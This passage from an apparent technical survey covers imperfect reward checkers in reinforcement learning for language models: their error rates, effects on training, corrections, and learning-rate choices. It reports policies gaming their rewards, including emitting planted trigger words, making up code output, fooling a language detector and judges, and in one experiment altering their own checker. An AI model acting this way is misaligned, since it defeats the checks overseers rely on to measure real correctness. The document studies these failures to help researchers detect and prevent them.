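The next step is to break the errors down by format, length and difficulty. Format is the easiest to test, because an auditor can make examples whose correct label is known. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) applied 43 rewriting rules to 4,990 reference answers. Some rules preserve the meaning, such as adding a full stop, and others change it, such as adding 1 to a number. The paper then ran four common checkers on the results, producing 307,420 verdicts.

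The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of equivalent answers. Two configurations of the same library, Hugging Face's Math-Verify, accepted 53.8% and 79.9%, and they disagreed on half of the pairs. Excluding the some 2,000 synthetic reference answers narrows the overall range to between 57.5% and 88.3%. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in Math-Verify's default configuration, so a few lines of clean-up code could remove most of them. A real policy doesn't write every format equally often, so an auditor has to weight each format by how often the policy uses it to turn these percentages into error rates for a training run.

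Xin also found a false positive that an average would hide. One checker accepts any number within 0.01% of the reference, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when the reference was smaller. Its overall false positive rate of 16% reflects only how many of the test answers were that large. This error would never occur on AIME problems, whose answers never exceed 999, but it could occur constantly on a dataset of large integers.

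The same checker failed to return a verdict on 12.7% of equivalent answers, but accepted all the others. Xin counts crashes separately from rejections, partly because a checker that crashes on every wrong answer would otherwise appear to have a false-positive rate of zero. But in a training library that scores crashes as 0, a crash on a right answer has the same effect as a false negative.

For length, the auditor should at least separate responses that hit the token limit, since many score 0 for never reaching an answer. Difficulty can matter even more. The survey cites a model judge, working without reference answers, that rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. These errors remove reward from problems where correct responses are already scarce.

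### Rates by type of checker

Answer matchers err mostly by rejecting right answers, because they compare a response with one written form of the answer, and a wrong answer rarely matches it by accident. Unit tests err mostly by accepting wrong programs, because they try a program on a limited set of inputs, and a wrong program can pass them all. Model judges also tend to err by accepting wrong answers. The figures below are from Gupta and Joshi unless the row names another source.

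| Checker | Wrong responses accepted | Right responses rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matchers, mathematics (Huang, Zeng and colleagues) | Under 1% of accepted responses were wrong | 14% on average, 22% on a harder dataset |
| Answer matchers, general science | – | 42–65% |
| Original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python problems | 15.3% of programs that a longer test suite rejects | – |
| Tests for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs | A known wrong fix passes on 28.5% of sampled tasks | – |
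| Tests that a language model wrote to repair weak test suites | – | 61.9% were defective and rejected the reference fix |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| A weak model judge with medical rubrics | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| The same with science rubrics | 19.8% | 4.4% |

These rows are not directly comparable. The SWE-bench figure of 28.5% is the share of tasks on which an attacker, after repeated attempts, found at least one wrong fix that passed, not the share of wrong fixes that pass. A single attempt succeeded on 18.4% of tasks. On inspection, only about half of the apparent false positives on MBPP were wrong programs. Errors in tests also persist, because a wrong program that passes a weak test suite once will pass it on every rollout, as Zhang points out in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026).

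The first row gives precision, the share of accepted responses that are right. A checker with high precision can still have a substantial false-positive rate. If 90% of responses are right and the checker accepts 86% of those, then at 99% precision it also accepts about 8% of the wrong ones.

AceMath-7B-RM and the model-written tests don't err in the usual direction. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction depends more on what a checker tests and who built it than on the type of checker. A team therefore can't take its error rates from a table like this one.

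### How much of the signal survives

The two error rates combine into a single factor. A right response earns an average reward of $1-\text{FNR}$ and a wrong one earns $\text{FPR}$. The difference is

$$J=1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR}$$

Let $p$ be the policy's true success rate on a prompt, and let $J=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$. The average reward is then $q=\text{FPR}+Jp$. GRPO subtracts this average, which gives right responses an average advantage of $J(1-p)$ and wrong ones $-Jp$. A perfect checker would give $1-p$ and $-p$, so the checker's errors multiply both advantages by $J$. At $J=0$ the reward carries no information about correctness, and below zero wrong responses receive higher rewards on average. Cai and colleagues prove that the expected policy gradient is also multiplied by $J$, assuming that errors depend only on whether the response is right.

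GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group this is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong responses is

$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

For a policy that is right 25% of the time:

| Checker | FPR | FNR | $J$ | Gap in normalised advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 2.31 |
| Strict | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 2.15 |
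| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 1.58 |
| Lenient | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 1.01 |

The lenient checker passes 46% of all responses, and more than half of the responses it passes are wrong. Right responses still earn a higher reward on average, because they are much more likely to pass than wrong ones.

The strict and lenient rows use percentages that Gupta and Joshi quote for a rule-based checker and a model judge on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems. The percentages come from an appendix by Cai and colleagues, where they are shares of all 500 responses. The rule-based checker rejected 52 right responses and accepted no wrong ones. The judge rejected 81 right responses and accepted 168 wrong ones. If half of the responses were right, the rule-based checker's FNR was 52/250, or 21%, and its $J$ was 0.79. On the same assumption, the judge's FNR was 32% and its FPR was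 67%, so its $J$ was 0.004. The judge's $J$ would stay below 0.04 whatever share of the responses was right, so its verdicts on this sample carried almost no information. Misreading the judge's percentages as conditional rates would give a $J$ of 0.50.

$J$ can also mislead when errors cluster. If one rare kind of wrong response always passes, the overall $J$ barely changes, but the policy may learn to produce that kind. An audit should therefore report error rates by category as well as overall.

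### Learned reward models

A reward model gives a score rather than a verdict, and often there is no reference answer. The usual measure is its accuracy on held-out comparisons, meaning how often it gives the higher score to the response that the annotator preferred. The annotators' own errors limit this accuracy. Suppose annotators pick the worse response with probability $e$, and the reward model picks the better one with probability $a$. If their errors are independent, the measured accuracy is

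$$m=a(1-e)+(1-a)e$$

If a fraction $e$ of the preference labels are wrong, even a perfect reward model would score only $1-e$. To estimate $e$, a team can have two annotators label the same pairs. If both err independently at rate $e$, they agree with probability $(1-e)^2+e^2$. Agreement on 75% of pairs would imply that $e$ is about 15%, which would limit measured accuracy to about 85%. The largest reward model in the summarisation reproduction scored 68.9%. If 15% of those labels were wrong, its true accuracy would be about 77%.

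This correction can make the reward model seem more accurate than it is. Some disagreements reflect different tastes, so neither annotator is wrong. And if the reward model has learned the annotators' mistakes, its errors are not independent of theirs, and its measured accuracy will overstate how often it picks the better response.

Length is a likely source of such shared errors, so the auditor should compute accuracy separately for pairs in which annotators preferred the longer response and pairs in which they preferred the shorter one. Suppose annotators preferred the longer response in 60% of held-out pairs, and the reward model agrees with them on 80% of those pairs but on only 50% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 68%, but it does no better than chance when annotators preferred the shorter response. PPO could then raise the reward just by making responses longer.

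Researchers can test whether a reward depends on other surface features by rewriting responses without changing their meaning. The survey describes a policy trained against a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps. When researchers rephrased the policy's responses, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared.

Even when the labels are good, a reward model's held-out accuracy is a limited guide to how well it trains policies, as Zheng and colleagues found with PPO-max. The survey cites a checklist-based judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard benchmark but trained better policies.

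### Repeating the audit during training

An audit before training measures the reward's errors on the starting policy's responses, but RL changes those responses, so the error rate can change too. Huang, Zeng and colleagues found that answer matchers rejected more correct responses from stronger models, partly because only those models could solve the problems with complicated answers. In another study from the survey, a judge without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. Auditing a stronger model's responses as well gives some idea of the errors to expect late in training. Training can also reduce errors, since the policy may learn to write its answers in the format that the checker accepts.

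False positives are harder to anticipate, because a policy may learn to produce responses that nobody thought to include in the audit. To test for them, Huang, Zeng and colleagues replaced the responses to 471 problems with ones that contained no valid answer, such as meaningless text or a bare claim to be correct. Verifiers that write out their reasoning before the verdict accepted up to 77.9% of one kind of these responses. Two versions of xVerify, which gives a verdict directly, accepted at most 1.1% of any of six representative kinds.

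They also measured the drift during training by sampling responses to 1,000 training prompts at each checkpoint and comparing the training reward with GPT-4o's verdicts. Fine-tuning had made one verifier more accurate on labelled data, but from about step 450 its rewards rose far above GPT-4o's. With the larger xVerify model, the gap stayed below 0.004. An untuned verifier that had failed many of the attacks also caused no visible trouble, perhaps because the policy was too weak to find its flaws. Gupta and Joshi caution that there is still little direct evidence about how error rates change during RL.

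Cai and colleagues track the false-negative rate (FNR) with less compute. They send a random 10% of the rule-based checker's rejections to a small judge and multiply the number it overturns by ten. If the checker accepts 400 of 1,024 responses and the judge overturns 12 of the 62 it sees, the estimate is 120 false negatives and an FNR of 120/520, or 23%. In one of their runs, 8.1% of all responses went to the judge, which overturned 23% of them. If the judge was always right, the checker was rejecting about half of all correct responses, which is high enough to justify checking some of the overturned verdicts by hand.

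This method never re-examines accepted responses, so it can't find false positives. The training logs can't be used to find them either, because they record a reward of 1 whether the accepted response was right or wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that the observations available during training are generally not enough to detect accepted errors, and that further feedback about correctness has to come from audits. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training. People should label part of the later sample, because the survey includes a case in which the policy's responses also fooled the stronger judge researchers were using to check the reward.

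## What wrong rewards do to training, and how to limit it

Two checkers with the same error rates can do very different amounts of damage. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates random errors, which depend only on whether the response is right, from systematic errors, which depend on something in the prompt or the response, such as its format. The policy can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones, because nothing about a response, apart from whether it is right, makes a random error more likely.

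### Random errors

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems, using PPO with no KL penalty and four responses per problem. For a random share of the problems, they flipped the reward of every response, so right answers got 0 and wrong answers got 1. With 40% of problems flipped, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with a peak of 75.85% with clean rewards. Training failed when they flipped 50% of problems, where $J$ is zero.

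This pattern fits the analysis in *Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, of when noise only slows learning and when it reverses it. In Gupta and Joshi's summary, learning slows to a rate proportional to $J$ when $J$ is positive, drifts when $J$ is zero and collapses when $J$ is negative. Flipping 40% of rewards gives $J=1-0.4-0.4=0.2$, which is small but positive.

The 72.02% is weaker evidence for noisy rewards than it looks. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded the policy for using phrases typical of careful reasoning, and accuracy on MATH-500 still peaked at 70.21%. Most of the rise from 5% therefore didn't require a reward based on correctness, so a reward only slightly correlated with correctness had little to add.

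The effect of wrong rewards also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B did much worse than the Qwen models even with clean rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 dropped to 0 when rewards were flipped for 30% of problems. $J$ was 0.4 in that run, so the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse. Lv and colleagues limit their claim of robustness to models that already reason well.

The two kinds of error do different amounts of harm, even at equal $J$. Gupta and Joshi report that at $J=0.3$, code-generation policies trained by Rad and colleagues scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with a clean reward. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain part of this. At the same $J$, for a prompt that the policy gets right 20% of the time, the gap in normalised advantage between right and wrong responses is 1.26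 if all the errors are false negatives. It is only 0.70 if they are all false positives, because the wrongly accepted responses add variance to the rewards.

### Whole groups and single responses

Random errors can also affect a whole group of responses together or each response separately. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) compared the two in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, using MBPP, a set of short Python problems. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 problems, sampled 16 responses to each, and used the share of unit tests passed as the reward. They then tested the trained model on 90 other problems with the correct tests.

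Flipping the rewards of whole groups lowered the policy's scores only slightly at noise rates up to 30%. The clean runs averaged 0.890 over two late evaluations. The noisy runs stayed within 1 point of that at every tested rate up to 20%, and were about 2 points below it at 30%. These averages come from only three to six seeds per setting, so the uncertainty is larger than the differences. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40%, the drop was clear, with the average peak score falling from 0.900 to 0.817.

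Flipping the rewards of 10% of individual responses lowered the best score more than flipping the rewards of 10% of groups. Individual flips lowered it from 0.900 to 0.864 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.905 to 0.866 for GLM4 9B, while group flips lowered it to 0.891 and 0.900, respectively. The results for individual flips come from only one or two seeds per model.

The arithmetic of GRPO gives a reason to expect this difference. Flipping a whole group turns its advantages $A$ into $-A$. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is

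$$(1-p)A+p(-A)=(1-2p)A$$

so at 10% noise the policy learns from 90% correct groups and 10% reversed ones, and on average the update points the right way. Separate flips at the same rate leave only $0.9^{16}$, or 19%, of groups untouched. They also create differences where none existed. Suppose all 16 responses are right and the checker wrongly rejects one. Without the error, every advantage would be zero. With it, the rejected response gets −3.87 and the other fifteen get +0.26 each. As the policy improves, more of its groups are entirely right, so these errors make up a growing share of the update. Flipping the whole group would have left every advantage at zero.

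Lv and colleagues disagree, arguing that flipping the rewards of single responses only makes the reward sparser, which slows training without changing the end result. They used PPO with a value network, which doesn't normalise rewards within a group, so the amplification in this example would not have appeared in their runs.

### Why some studies find large losses

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that under a KL penalty, random errors also lower the accuracy at which training settles. Leaving out a small stabilising constant, their result for one prompt is

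$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\exp\left(\frac{J}{\beta\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\right),\qquad q=\text{FPR}+Jp$$

where $p$ is the final success rate, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy's success rate, and $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. The fraction in the exponent is the gap in normalised advantage divided by $\beta$. Errors narrow the gap, so the policy gains less from moving away from the reference.

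How much this matters depends on $\beta$. If the reference policy is right 20% of the time and $\beta=1$, training settles at 68% accuracy with a perfect checker and at 45% with one that flips 20% of rewards. With $\beta=0.1$, both figures are above 99.99%. So if training runs long enough to settle, the penalty can't by itself cause a large loss of accuracy at the coefficients most teams use.

The experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues produced large losses for some models. Gupta and Joshi give a range of 0.2 to 30.7 points for independent flips of single rewards. The runs had a fixed number of epochs, so models that learned more slowly finished with lower accuracy. They also did not clip the importance ratio, and restoring the clip raised the noisy baseline by about 6 points in a short test. Part of the worst loss therefore probably comes from the setup, and the loss should be smaller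 in a PPO or GRPO run with ordinary clipping.

### Errors the policy can trigger

Egashira and colleagues deliberately added errors to an otherwise perfect checker. The models added and subtracted decimal numbers, so the researchers could compute the true reward throughout training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using new problems at every step. With the perfect checker, average reward rose from about 0.2 to 0.9.

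Two of the errors that Gupta and Joshi planted in the checker made it accept any response containing a particular word. They report accuracy of 85.6% with the perfect checker, 64.3% when that word was a polite opening, and 0.6% when it was the name of a programming language.

When the rewarded word was the polite one, the policy put it at the start of its response and then solved most problems correctly. Once nearly every response contained the word, nearly every response got full reward, and learning stopped because the rewards barely differed. When the rewarded word was the programming one, the policy also wrote code and then made up the code's output. The updates reinforced this habit, and the policy stopped doing the arithmetic.

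The theory for random errors can't explain that collapse. This checker never rejected a right answer, so $J$ was $1-\text{FPR}$ and could not go below zero. The theory therefore predicts that, at worst, learning stops. The collapse happened because a wrong answer containing the word got the same reward as a right answer and was easier to write.

To predict which triggers do this, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger $t$:

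$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i\in S_t}A^*(y_i)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of responses that contain the trigger and $A^*$ is the advantage each response would get from a perfect checker. In the earlier group of eight with two right responses, a right response had an advantage of +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. If three responses contain the trigger and one of them is right, $C(t)$ is +0.19. If all three are wrong, it is −0.58.

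They then trained a separate policy for each of several three-word triggers, which appeared in 5% to 15% of the starting model's responses. Among the more frequent triggers, those with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and those with a positive one usually led to a plateau. Among the rarer triggers, those with a positive conditional advantage still spread, because the policy learned them along with correct behaviour, while those with a negative one mostly died out before doing harm. A team can estimate a trigger's frequency and conditional advantage before training from a labelled sample of responses, but only for triggers it has thought of.

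A checker with a lower error rate can even make training worse. One version accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one, whether above or below it. By about step 50 it was accepting almost everything and accuracy had levelled off. Another version accepted near misses on one side only. It made fewer errors at the start, but training went worse, especially for OLMo3-7B, probably because the reward pushed the policy to err in that direction on every answer.

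Systematic false negatives did less damage because the policy could learn to avoid them. In the most extreme test, the checker rejected every response in English, so the false-negative rate started near 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic. The false negatives only delayed the gains in accuracy, but few users would want the resulting models. If the checker rejects every answer to a class of problems, the policy can't find an answer that earns a reward, so it learns nothing from those problems.

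Plesner and colleagues replaced unit tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge that read the code and predicted whether each test would pass. The judge's errors were its own, not deliberately added. The policy's true score rose from 0.487 to 0.704 by step 39 and then declined to 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy reached 0.871. Both judges passed more than 90% of correct code, but the smaller one passed more incorrect code. Each judge was used in only one run, so this comparison can't show which difference between the judges mattered.

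Chance can determine whether the policy finds an error in the reward. Gupta and Joshi describe ten training runs that used a model judge and differed only in their random seed. Five collapsed, mostly onto empty responses that became fixed within about 170 steps. In another experiment, the policy could alter its own checker, and two of eight models learned to do so. One successful run with a weak judge therefore doesn't show that the judge is safe to train against.

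### "Good enough" or "destructive"?

Plesner and colleagues' title seems to contradict *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026). Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that this lowered scores by an average of 1.5 points across five mathematics benchmarks when 10% of the references were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

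The type of error explains much of the difference. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that a wrong reference affects training only if the policy writes responses that match it. Suppose the policy answers a question correctly 50% of the time, makes one common mistake 30% of the time and makes various other mistakes 20% of the time. If the wrong reference is a number the policy never produces, every response gets 0 and the question has no effect. If the wrong reference is the common mistake, the checker rejects all the right answers and accepts 60% of the wrong ones. $J$ for that question is then −0.6, and the update makes the common mistake more likely.

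It also matters whether the same errors repeat. Plesner and colleagues drew new reward errors at random each time a problem came up. At 48 problems per step, 260 steps amount to about 33 passes over their 374 training problems, so at 20% noise nearly every problem had the correct reward on most of its visits. A wrong reference answer, by contrast, stays wrong on every visit. Their result therefore applies to judges whose mistakes vary from one visit to the next, and they say it doesn't cover persistent blind spots.

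The two results may not conflict at low error rates. For peak scores at 10% noise, Plesner and colleagues report an interval from a 2.6-point loss to a 1.4-point gain, which includes the 1.5-point loss that Zhu and Kang found. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but both results are compatible with a loss of a point or two.

Training can also look more robust to noise than it is when some of the answers labelled wrong are actually right. Bridgewater's *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* cites earlier work in which training on "100% incorrect" answers lowered performance by only about 5%. Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of one set of supposedly wrong answers were right, because the original references were incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

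The effect of wrong rewards also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed under the same random flips that Qwen2.5-7B tolerated, and the losses that El Mansouri and colleagues measured varied widely between models. Of the 46 studies Gupta and Joshi count that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. It is therefore reasonable to say "good enough" for Qwen models trained with modest, changing errors on mathematics or short programs. A team working with another model family has little evidence and should run its own test, using the kind of errors its checker makes.

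### Learned reward models

Researchers met the same problem earlier in RLHF, where the reward is always an approximation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied how policies over-optimise a learned reward model. Past some point, the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure gets worse. The failed PPO run by Zheng and colleagues and the 4-billion-parameter judge both fit this description.

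A more accurate reward model helps, but not in proportion to its accuracy. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps on open-ended requests, using reward models with 85%, 75% and 65% accuracy on held-out comparisons. GPT-4o then compared the policies on 200 prompts. The policy trained with the 85% model beat the one trained with the 75% model by a net 4% of prompts, or eight prompts, which could easily be chance. It beat the policy trained with the 65% model by a net 25%.

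The reward models differed in score variance as well as accuracy. The 65% model scored most responses near 0.5, and its scores had about a third of the variance of the 85% model's, so good and bad responses earned similar rewards. The runs were also short, at 200 steps, and over-optimisation might have led to different results for the 85% and 75% models later in training.

Later work on judges that score responses against a list of criteria shows the drift more directly. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained on medical questions with a weak judge. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that the response did not meet rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge. But when other judges compared whole responses without seeing the criteria, they still preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge had applied the list correctly, but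 the list left out things that made a response good, which a better judge could not fix.

### Correcting the update

If a team knows how often its checker errs, it can adjust the training update. Cai and colleagues propose two ways to do this. The *backward correction* replaces the observed reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\text{FPR}}{1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR}}$$

With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 30%, the corrected reward is (1 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1 − 0.3) = 1.5 for an accepted response and −0.1/0.6 = −0.17 for a rejected one. A right response has a 70% chance of being accepted and a 30% chance of being rejected, so its corrected reward averages 1. A wrong response averages 0. The corrected reward therefore matches the true reward on average, but never for a single response. When both error rates are 45%, the two values become +5.5 and −4.5, and the extra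 variance can destabilise training.

The *forward correction* needs only the false-negative rate. It drops the reward and multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by a weight:

$$w=\begin{cases}\text{FNR} & \text{if the checker accepts}\\ \text{FNR}-1 & \text{if it rejects}\end{cases}$$

With the same error rates, the weights are +0.3 for accepted responses and −0.7 for rejected ones. Right responses average 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, and wrong ones average 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6. The update makes wrong responses less likely, so right ones become more likely because probabilities must sum to 1. The expected update has the same direction as it would with error-free rewards and is $J$ times as large.

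GRPO can cancel the backward correction. The correction subtracts a constant from every reward and divides by another constant, which has no effect after GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore apply both corrections in place of the normalised advantage. Even then, if the error rates are the same for every prompt and training subtracts a baseline, the backward correction only multiplies the update by $1/J$. Egashira and colleagues describe this correction as effectively a change in learning rate. It does more when there is a KL penalty, because it restores the balance between the reward and the penalty.

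Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker rejected correct answers in certain formats. With real checkers, the corrections by Cai and colleagues added 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues corrected for the errors of existing reward models and gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code.

The forward correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong references even with the true error rates. This is expected, since the correction assumes the same rates for every question and can't reverse the update on questions where $J$ is negative. Nobody has tested either correction against a false positive that the policy can trigger. There is little reason to think they would work, because the rate in the formula would be out of date as soon as the policy found the trigger.

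### Improving the checker

Other remedies reduce the errors themselves. The table shows which error researchers tested each one on. The figures are from Gupta and Joshi, except those for alternating checkers, which are from Egashira and colleagues.

| Remedy | Error in the test | Result | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small model (TinyV) rechecks rejected answers | Right answers that rules reject | 2.6–2.8 points more, for 6% more time per step | False-positive rate of the small model not reported |
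| xVerify replaces Math-Verify | Errors of answer-matching rules | 0.8 points more | Much more accurate as a classifier, but a small gain in training |
| Fine-tuning a judge on exploits already found | False positives the policy discovers | Prevented all eight collapses on two datasets | A new search still found responses that fooled the judge |
| Alternating with a trusted checker | Planted false positives | Every 10 steps turned plateaus into delays; every 2 steps prevented collapse | The policy usually keeps the trigger |
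| Repairing the 18 worst test suites | Wrong programs that pass | Removed about half of these false positives | Suites that nobody audited |
| Checking the reference answers again | Wrong references | The only remedy that worked for these | Cost of labelling |

Rechecking rejected answers with a second checker suits mathematics, where most grading errors are correct answers marked wrong. But any wrong answer the second checker accepts earns a reward. This replaces an error that slows training with one the policy may learn to trigger, so the team needs to measure the second checker's false positive rate before using it.

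In the experiment with alternating checkers, the faulty checker's false-positive rate still rose to nearly 100% in most cases. By then it gave every response the same reward and had no effect on the policy, so all the learning came from the steps with the trusted checker. A team that can run a trusted checker on every second step might do better to skip the other steps.

### Stopping on an independent score

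The simplest safeguard is to score the policy regularly with something other than the training reward and keep the best checkpoint. For the run with the 4-billion-parameter judge, Plesner and colleagues got such a score by executing the unit tests. Stopping at step 39 would have kept a score of 0.704 instead of 0.652. In the phrase-reward run by Lv and colleagues, held-out accuracy also fell after its peak, because the responses grew so long that they hit the length limit before giving an answer. Both groups looked back at a finished run, so neither tested a stopping rule chosen in advance.

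Stopping early preserves what the policy has learned but doesn't improve the reward. The 0.704 is still far below the 0.900 reached with clean rewards. The checks also have to be frequent. In one set of experiments that Gupta and Joshi cite, policies began to exploit biases planted in a judge after 68 to 478 steps, so a team that evaluates every 100 steps could notice the decline well after it starts.

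The independent score should come from something unlikely to share the training reward's errors, such as executed tests or human labels on a small sample. Picking the checkpoint with the highest score makes that score a little too high, so the team should report results from a separate set of problems.

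## Choosing the learning rate and the clip range

Once a team trusts its reward, it has to decide how far each update may move the policy, mainly by setting the learning rate and the clip range. The learning rate comes first because clipping has no effect on the first update of each batch.

### Typical learning rates

A learning rate of $10^{-6}$ is a common choice when RL updates all of a model's weights. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for training a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics, raised the rate to $10^{-6}$ over the first 20 rollout steps and held it there. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same rate for models of 8 and 30 billion parameters. It used $10^{-5}$ when training only LoRA adapters, small matrices added to a frozen model.

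Because AdamW rescales each gradient, the learning rate is roughly the most that any weight can change in one update. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, moving a weight by 0.001 takes about a thousand updates in the same direction.

A low learning rate slows training. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, Lian (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO at a rate of $10^{-6}$ and at a higher rate. At the higher rate, the model reached better accuracy sooner, but its accuracy fluctuated more and the policy's entropy fell faster.

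PPO needs a second learning rate for its value network, also called the critic. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, trained small Qwen models to shop on a simulated website and to solve box-pushing puzzles. They report that training could stall or diverge unless the critic's learning rate was about 5 to 10 times the policy's. They settled on $10^{-5}$ for the critic and $10^{-6}$ for the policy.

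The critic has to keep up with the policy as it improves. Suppose the policy's success rate on a prompt has risen from 30% to 60%, but the critic still predicts 0.3. Correct responses then get an advantage of +0.7 and wrong ones −0.3, instead of +0.4 and −0.6. The average advantage is +0.3 rather than zero, which makes the gradient noisier.

The ratio of 5 to 10 probably depends on how the critic starts. Li and colleagues attached a new output layer to a pre-trained language model, so their critic had to learn to predict rewards from scratch. In Huang and colleagues' summarisation reproduction, the value network started as a copy of the reward model, and a single learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$ was enough for the PPO stage.

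### A failure that depended on the learning rate

In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) varied only the learning rate. They used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that could already click, type and navigate in MiniWoB, a set of small web tasks. Each episode earned a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. They then tested the model on 55 episodes (11 tasks with five task seeds each) using greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token.

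| Learning rate | Success rate | Paired difference from the starting model, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.1% | – |
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | 52.7% | +3.6 (0 to +10.9) |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 49.1% | 0 |
| $1\times10^{-5}$, three runs | 33.3% | −15.0 (−20.9 to −9.5) |
| $2\times10^{-5}$, two runs | 0% | −49.1 (−62.7 to −36.4) |

Training at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ did not change the model's performance, $10^{-5}$ made it clearly worse, and $2\times10^{-5}$ made the model unusable. The failing models wrote invalid output rather than exploiting the reward. Invalid output caused 63% of episodes to fail at $10^{-5}$ and 98% at $2\times10^{-5}$.

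The gain at $3\times10^{-6}$ was two extra episodes out of 55. Gan and colleagues tested that configuration again with 25 task seeds, and one trained model beat the starting model by 5.1 points (p = 0.001). That p-value assumes the 275 episodes are independent, but episodes of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. When they accounted for this, the interval for the gain reached zero. They then trained the same configuration with six training seeds. The six models scored between 45.5% and 52.7%. Their mean was 49.7%, close to the starting model's 49.1%, so the best run's gain came from a lucky seed.

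To locate the damage, researchers restored parts of the starting model in models damaged by training. After training at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, restoring only the attention layers raised success on a harder subset of tasks from 11% to 37%, which matched the starting model, and restoring only the feed-forward layers raised it to 40%. After training at $2\times10^{-5}$, restoring any single part recovered almost none of the lost performance.

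The size of the weight change was not a useful warning sign. Weights had moved slightly less in the collapsed models than in the degraded ones. They moved about twice as far in a run at $2\times10^{-5}$ with a KL penalty, yet that model had the same result as the starting model on all 55 episodes. A team should therefore monitor the model's output and held-out score rather than the size of the weight change.

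The learning rate at which training suffers also depends on the other settings. When the rate rose gradually and then decayed, training dipped but recovered at peaks of $8\times10^{-6}$ and $1.5\times10^{-5}$, while a peak of $2\times10^{-5}$ still did harm.

No rate produced a convincing gain on these 11 tasks, which Gan and colleagues attribute to the tasks themselves. GRPO learns from sampled responses, and on these tasks the starting model succeeded less often when it sampled (32–38%) than under greedy decoding (49%). They then chose ten other tasks where sampling did better than greedy decoding, and the best run raised success on those from 20% to 42%. A rate of $3\times10^{-6}$ gained 12 points with one seed and 18 with another. At $10^{-5}$, one seed lost 6 points and the other gained 18, so a single run near the harmful range can make a rate look better or worse than it is.

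Comparing sampled with greedy success before training takes little compute, but it may not predict GRPO's benefit as well as this contrast suggests. The study selected tasks on which greedy decoding did relatively badly, which may account for some of the gain. It also scored every model with greedy decoding, so the 11-task result would not show any improvement in the sampled responses. It used only one model family and one set of short tasks.

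For a new setup, it makes sense to start with a learning rate near $10^{-6}$, raise it by factors of two or three in short runs, and test the best rate with several seeds before the long run. That rate should be well below the first one that harms training.

### Clipping does not bound the policy

The clip range limits the objective. It doesn't limit how far the policy can move, though it is often described that way, and the difference shows up over two updates. In the earlier example, a token with probability 0.50, a positive advantage and a clip range of 0.2 had a limit of 0.60.

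1. At the first update the ratio is 1, so the token contributes its full gradient. Suppose the learning rate is high enough for this update to take the probability to 0.70.
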